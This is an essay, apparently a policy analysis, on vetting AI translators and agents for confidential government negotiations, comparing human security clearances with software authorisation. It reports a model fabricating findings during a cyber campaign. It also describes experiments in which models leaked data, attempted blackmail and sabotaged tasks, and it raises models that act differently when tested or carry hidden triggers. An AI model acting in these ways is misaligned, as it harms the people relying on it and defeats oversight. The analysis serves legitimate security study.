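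A state-backed group in China has already used Claude to sort what it stole, according to investigators. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* reports that Claude did roughly 80% to 90% of the work in the campaign, including summarising what it found. Chowdhary puts the number of targets at about 30 organisations. Anthropic said that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made them up. A model searching stolen transcripts could likewise mistake a negotiator's bluff for a real limit, but an analyst can check the few passages it picks out.

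When analysts had to do the listening themselves, a mid-sized gas deal was probably safe because it wasn't worth their time. Now an agency can keep everything it steals and search it for the gas deal when someone asks. Old transcripts also become more useful, because they may show what a ministry's negotiators tend to say just before they concede.

### What a leak could cost

Suppose the company is selling its stake in the gas field to the ministry. The company would accept as little as $60 million and the ministry would pay up to $100 million, so a deal creates $40 million of value for the two sides to divide. If they split it evenly, the price is $80 million.

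Suppose another state obtains a transcript of the ministry's private discussion and passes the limit to the company, which holds out for $98 million and gets it. The leak costs the ministry $18 million. If using the tool adds a 2% chance of this happening, the expected cost is 2% of $18 million, or $360,000.

The 2% is made up, and there are no good data to replace it. It is meant to be the chance that someone obtains the record, finds the limit in it and gets it to the company before the parties sign. It should include only the risk that the tool adds, which may be close to zero if a foreign agency is already listening through the minister's phone. The company might also use the information more cautiously and push the price only to $85 million.

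| Added chance of a leak in time | Expected cost if the price rises to $85m | Expected cost if the price rises to $98m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $18,000 |
| 2% | $100,000 | $360,000 |
| 10% | $500,000 | $1.8m |

Whether the tool is worth using depends heavily on what it does. If it saves an aide 20 hours of minute-taking at $100 an hour, the benefit is $2,000, so it is worth using only if the chance of an $18 million leak is below one in 9,000. A translator that helps the two sides reach a deal can justify much more risk. A deal at $80 million is worth $20 million to the ministry, so at a 2% risk of a leak, the translator is worth using if it raises the chance of a deal by more than 1.8 percentage points. But if local software could do the same job with a 0.5% risk, the ministry should be willing to pay up to $270,000 more for it.

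The calculation assumes that the ministry gives in. The company gains $20 million from a deal at $80 million and $38 million from one at $98 million, so holding out pays off on average unless the chance that the ministry walks away is above about 47%. If the ministry does walk away, it loses $20 million instead of $18 million, so its side of the calculation hardly changes. But a collapse destroys the whole $40 million that the two sides stood to gain, rather than just moving money between them as a higher price does.

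The estimate also treats the deal in isolation. A ministry that uses the same tool in 50 such negotiations a year has an expected annual cost of $18 million. If one breach would expose all 50, the ministry would lose nothing in most years and up to $900 million in about one year out of 50. Few ministries could absorb that loss, so a cautious one should give the risk more weight than its average cost alone would justify.

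The ministry can avoid most of the $18 million loss by not recording its limit. Negotiators discuss limits in private, so the ministry could use the translator in joint sessions and turn everything off when it confers alone. A thief would then get only a record of offers that the company has already heard. That record could still help a rival buyer, who could offer $81 million after learning that the ministry has offered $80 million.

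## Security clearances for people, authorisation for software

American officials look into an interpreter's debts, relatives abroad and past conduct before granting her the security clearance she needs to hear a classified negotiating position. No AI tool holds such a clearance. Officials instead decide whether a particular computer system may handle information up to a stated level of sensitivity, a decision called an authorisation to operate.

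A classified conversation requires both cleared people and authorised software. If the ministry in the gas talks followed American rules, an aide with a top-secret clearance would still commit a breach by whispering the minister's limit into an unauthorised translation app on his phone. An aide without a clearance wouldn't be entitled to read classified material just because it was on an approved laptop.

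### What a clearance examines

The US criteria are in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4. The subjects of its thirteen guidelines include allegiance, foreign influence, finances, alcohol, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Adjudicators weigh a person's whole record, including how recent any misconduct was and whether someone could use it for blackmail. They must resolve any doubt against the applicant, although an agency can grant an exception if it can manage the risk.

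Under a 2009 executive order, a person with a clearance must also sign a secrecy agreement and have a need to know the particular information before getting access to it. For example, being cleared for arms-control talks does not give an interpreter the right to read a file about gas.

Agencies used to reinvestigate people every five or ten years. Under a reform called *Trusted Workforce 2.0*, they are replacing this with continuous automated checks of criminal, financial and other records. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that, after contractors complained, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most of the vetting, is gathering more information on how it resolves the resulting alerts. Although an AI tool can't hold a clearance, it can help decide who gets one. One of the agency's officials said AI could cut parts of the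 vetting process from "months to hours" (Defense One, 2026).

Software can't hold a security clearance, most immediately because the directive covers only a "person". Congress or the president could change that, but many of the criteria, such as those on debt and drinking, would make little sense for software. Others have rough equivalents. For example, a translation tool built by a company under a foreign government's control has something like a foreign tie. The larger difficulty is that the system depends on someone who can make a promise and go to prison for breaking it. Vetting can fail, as it did with Mariam Thompson, a contract linguist with a top-secret clearance, but she could still be punished. In 2021 a federal judge sentenced her to 23 years for passing the names of US informants to a man with ties to Hezbollah.

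### How software gets permission

NIST, the US government's standards agency, divides the process into seven steps. An agency that wanted an AI translator for the gas talks would go through them roughly as follows:

1. Prepare: the agency names the people responsible and decides how much risk it will tolerate.
2. Categorise: officials rate the harm if the system leaked information, altered it or stopped working. A mistranslated offer does harm even if nothing leaks.
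3. Select: they choose safeguards from NIST's catalogue, such as encryption, access logs and staff screening.
4. Implement: engineers put the safeguards in place and document them.
5. Assess: assessors test whether the safeguards work as intended.
6. Authorise: a senior official weighs the remaining risk and approves the system, perhaps with conditions, or refuses.
7. Monitor: the agency watches for changes and new threats, and the official can withdraw approval.

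The senior official may accept a known weakness if the system is useful enough, whereas an adjudicator is supposed to resolve any doubt against the applicant. This difference is reasonable because an agency can usually restrict a program more tightly than a person. But it means an authorisation is not a finding that the software is trustworthy.

The Pentagon and the White House have both recently changed these rules. In September 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced a five-phase replacement for its version of the framework. It said the old version relied too heavily on static checklists, and the new process puts more weight on continuous monitoring. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) made NIST's standards the minimum for national security systems, including those that handle classified information,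 unless a government committee decides otherwise. The memorandum makes agency heads accountable for defending these systems and lets the director of the National Security Agency issue emergency directives about them.

The FedRAMP programme lets agencies share much of the work of checking commercial cloud services that handle unclassified information. A provider goes through one security review, traditionally at a low, moderate or high level, and agencies can reuse the results. An official at each agency must still approve that agency's use of the service. Since 2025 FedRAMP has been moving towards a faster process, called 20x, that relies more on automated evidence.

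The Pentagon adds its own impact levels for cloud services. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information, Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, and Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Officials also refer to a Level 7, generally for more highly classified networks. (Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist separately.)

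Intelligence agencies authorise their systems under Intelligence Community Directive 503, which takes a similar risk-based approach and encourages agencies to accept one another's assessments. Under Directive 705, officials may normally discuss or store the most sensitive intelligence only in an accredited facility with controlled entry and soundproofing. Personal phones, laptops and smartwatches normally stay outside, and anyone who needs an electronic hearing aid has to get it approved.

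If the ministry's team prepared for the gas talks in such a room, the aide would have to leave the device with the translation app in a locker. The rule is crude because it also keeps out devices that record nothing. But nobody at the door has to work out which apps are running, which is a considerable advantage when a note-taker can run unseen.

### A linguist and an AI translator compared

| | Human linguist | AI translator |
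|---|---|---|
| Who or what officials vet | The individual | The whole system, including software, servers, network connections and the provider's safeguards |
| What they check | Allegiance, foreign ties, debts, conduct and past handling of secrets | Access controls, encryption, logging and where data goes; accuracy if the agency chooses to test it |
| How often | Before access, then through continuous record checks | Before use, then through monitoring, with a new review after significant changes |
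| Who answers for a breach | The linguist, who can lose her career or go to prison | The agency and its authorising official, a user who broke the rules, and the provider under its contract |
| How access ends | The agency suspends or revokes her clearance, and she can seek a review | The agency disconnects the system or ends the contract |

Software authorisation is weakest at assigning responsibility for a breach. In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), the British researchers Martin and Mercer write that nobody has settled whether an AI system could be meaningfully accountable, or who should be accountable instead. Government rules do hold the official who signs the authorisation accountable. But an official who accepted a documented risk in good faith is unlikely to face anything like Thompson's sentence, and an agency head may answer for hundreds of systems.

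An agency may find it easier to withdraw access from one linguist than from a model on which thousands of people rely, even though software has no right to a hearing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI issued a week before the cybersecurity memorandum, orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows waivers of up to a year where national security requires the relationship. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the government as a large customer of a technology that it "cannot easily walk away from".

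### What governments have approved

In March 2024 the US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft Copilot. Its cybersecurity office thought the assistant could leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved. In September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would offer Copilot to up to 6,000 staff, with stronger data protections. The decisions are compatible because the ban concerned the commercial version, and the House had planned to evaluate a version designed for government.

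The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT joined it on 31 August 2026 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), and xAI's Grok arrived the same day. ChatGPT is approved for unclassified work. About three million military and civilian staff can use the platform, and more than two million did so in one week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

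This kind of approval covers one installation of a model, with its own servers, settings and contract. A Pentagon employee who is allowed to put a sensitive document into ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is still barred from putting it into ChatGPT on her phone. In January 2026 Politico reported that the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. He had permission to use the tool, and none of the documents was classified, but the uploads set off automatic security warnings.

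The model behind a service can also change while the service remains in use. Reuters reported that the State Department switched its chatbot, StateChat, from an Anthropic model to an OpenAI model in March 2026, after the administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

Britain also treats people and systems separately. Officials who need regular access to top-secret material go through developed vetting, which includes a detailed interview about their finances and private lives. The Ministry of Defence moved away from one-off accreditation of computer systems in 2023 and now makes the people running a programme responsible for its security throughout its life. The government has built its own AI tools, including Redbox, which officials could use with documents marked up to "official-sensitive", and a note-taker called Minute, which 25 English councils began testing in 2025.

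### What neither system fully covers

An authorisation can require a provider to screen its employees, but the screening may be much less thorough than a clearance investigation. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China, who had no clearances, to help maintain authorised Pentagon cloud systems that held sensitive unclassified information. Americans with clearances, called "digital escorts", entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using China-based engineers for this work.

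Even if an AI model runs on the government's own servers, one of the provider's employees could have tampered with it before delivery. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) therefore suggests helping AI companies qualify for classified work and designing clearance-like checks for companies that don't do such work. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes five levels of vetting, depending on what an employee can access, but acknowledges that companies may need government help to vet people well enough. Even with vetting, foreign agents are "difficult to catch", according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026).

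**Model updates.** A provider can replace a model without changing the encryption, logs or network. A check of those safeguards would find nothing wrong, even if the new model discloses confidential information that the old one did not. The White House directive on AI requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

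This helps, but the directive doesn't define a material change. Under the safest reading, any new version of the model would count, and the agency would repeat its tests before accepting it. That takes time, but the directive also tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models rapidly. An agency that delays an update may also delay a security fix.

Suppose the ministry trains one model on its gas files and offers it to every official with a secret clearance. An official in the fisheries department might ask about past energy deals and learn the minister's negotiating limit, although he has no need to know it. The ministry can't easily remove that information from the model for one user and keep it for another.

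A better design leaves the gas files out of the training data. Instead, the software looks up documents when someone asks a question, and opens only those that person may read. It must also keep one user's conversation out of the next user's answers. This is harder when agencies share models, and the White House directive calls for exchanges of AI data and models that several separate networks can use.

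Permissions on individual files may still not be enough. Under American rules, a collection of unclassified facts can be classified if together they reveal something that none does alone. An agent that reads fifty routine shipping and budget files could write a summary that the system it runs on isn't authorised to hold. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot that will use AI to manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Such software might catch some of these combinations, but it would have to read a great deal of sensitive material.

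### Should agencies vet AI agents like employees?

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, propose extending the government's programmes against insider threats to AI models. By their definition, an insider has authorised access and does harm with it, deliberately or by mistake. AI models increasingly have such access. The researchers report that models now run on Level 6 and 7 networks, and that agents that staff build on GenAI.mil may work with Level 5 data. In experiments, models have leaked information, attempted blackmail and sabotaged tasks, though the researchers note that this doesn't show how models will behave in ordinary use.

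Most existing insider-threat rules refer only to people. The official British definition of an insider, quoted by Martin and Mercer, begins with "any person". Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and limit the damage it could do if it got past the tests and monitoring. They also want agencies to decide in advance what behaviour disqualifies a model and how to cut off its access. Three of the four researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for this kind of behaviour, so they have some interest in the conclusion.

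Software is clearly easier to test than people. An agency can try 3,000 different ways to get a secret out of a model and count how many work, but it can't test an interpreter with 3,000 different bribes. Martin and Mercer suggest that, with enough resources, evaluating a language model might take a day.

A model that never leaks in testing may still leak often in use. If it leaks in none of 3,000 independent trials, the testers can be about 95% confident that its leak rate is below 0.1%. If two million users each made one comparable request a week, a rate just below 0.1% would mean almost 2,000 leaks a week. The true number would probably be far lower, because most real requests are harmless. But to show with the same confidence that there would be fewer than two leaks a week, the testers would need about three million trials without a leak. These calculations also assume that the trials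 resemble what users and attackers do.

A more basic objection is that good behaviour in tests doesn't establish loyalty. A model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, as some models in the workplace experiments described earlier appeared to do. It might also contain a hidden instruction triggered by a certain date or phrase, which no reasonable number of ordinary trials would reveal.

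One reply is that clearances don't establish loyalty either. The Security Executive Agent's directive states that there is "no positive test for allegiance", only warning signs. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years while holding a clearance. If officials accept imperfect evidence about people, they can't reject a test for AI just because it is imperfect.

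This reply is sound but incomplete, because vetting a person draws on much more than tests. Investigators look at years of conduct when the applicant had no reason to think anyone was assessing her, and at pressures such as debt that might lead her to betray a secret. She also knows that she could go to prison for revealing one. A new model has no comparable history, and nobody knows how to deter it in the same way. The nearest substitutes are investigating who built the model, what they trained it on and who could have altered it, and reviewing records of how it has behaved in real use.

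Another reply is that loyalty is the wrong thing to look for in software. Martin and Mercer think integrity, competence and consistency apply to AI reasonably well, but good intentions less so. An agency mainly needs to know what a model will do and what it is able to do, and it can restrict a model's abilities much more tightly than a person's. The directive on clearances warns that no amount of oversight can replace an individual's integrity, but this warning matters less for a model that runs on an isolated machine and keeps nothing.

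This reply is stronger, and it supports most of what Pistillo and colleagues recommend. It is also a reason not to treat the result as a clearance. People might assume that a "cleared" model is safe with anything up to its level. Thousands of copies could also share one undetected flaw, whereas a disloyal linguist can usually betray only what she has seen. Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the insider risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk people pose.

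Agencies should adopt the continuous monitoring and quick withdrawal of access used in security clearances, but grant software permission for one task at a time. In the gas talks, an agent drafting the next morning's offer would get only the terms of that offer and the relevant contract clauses.
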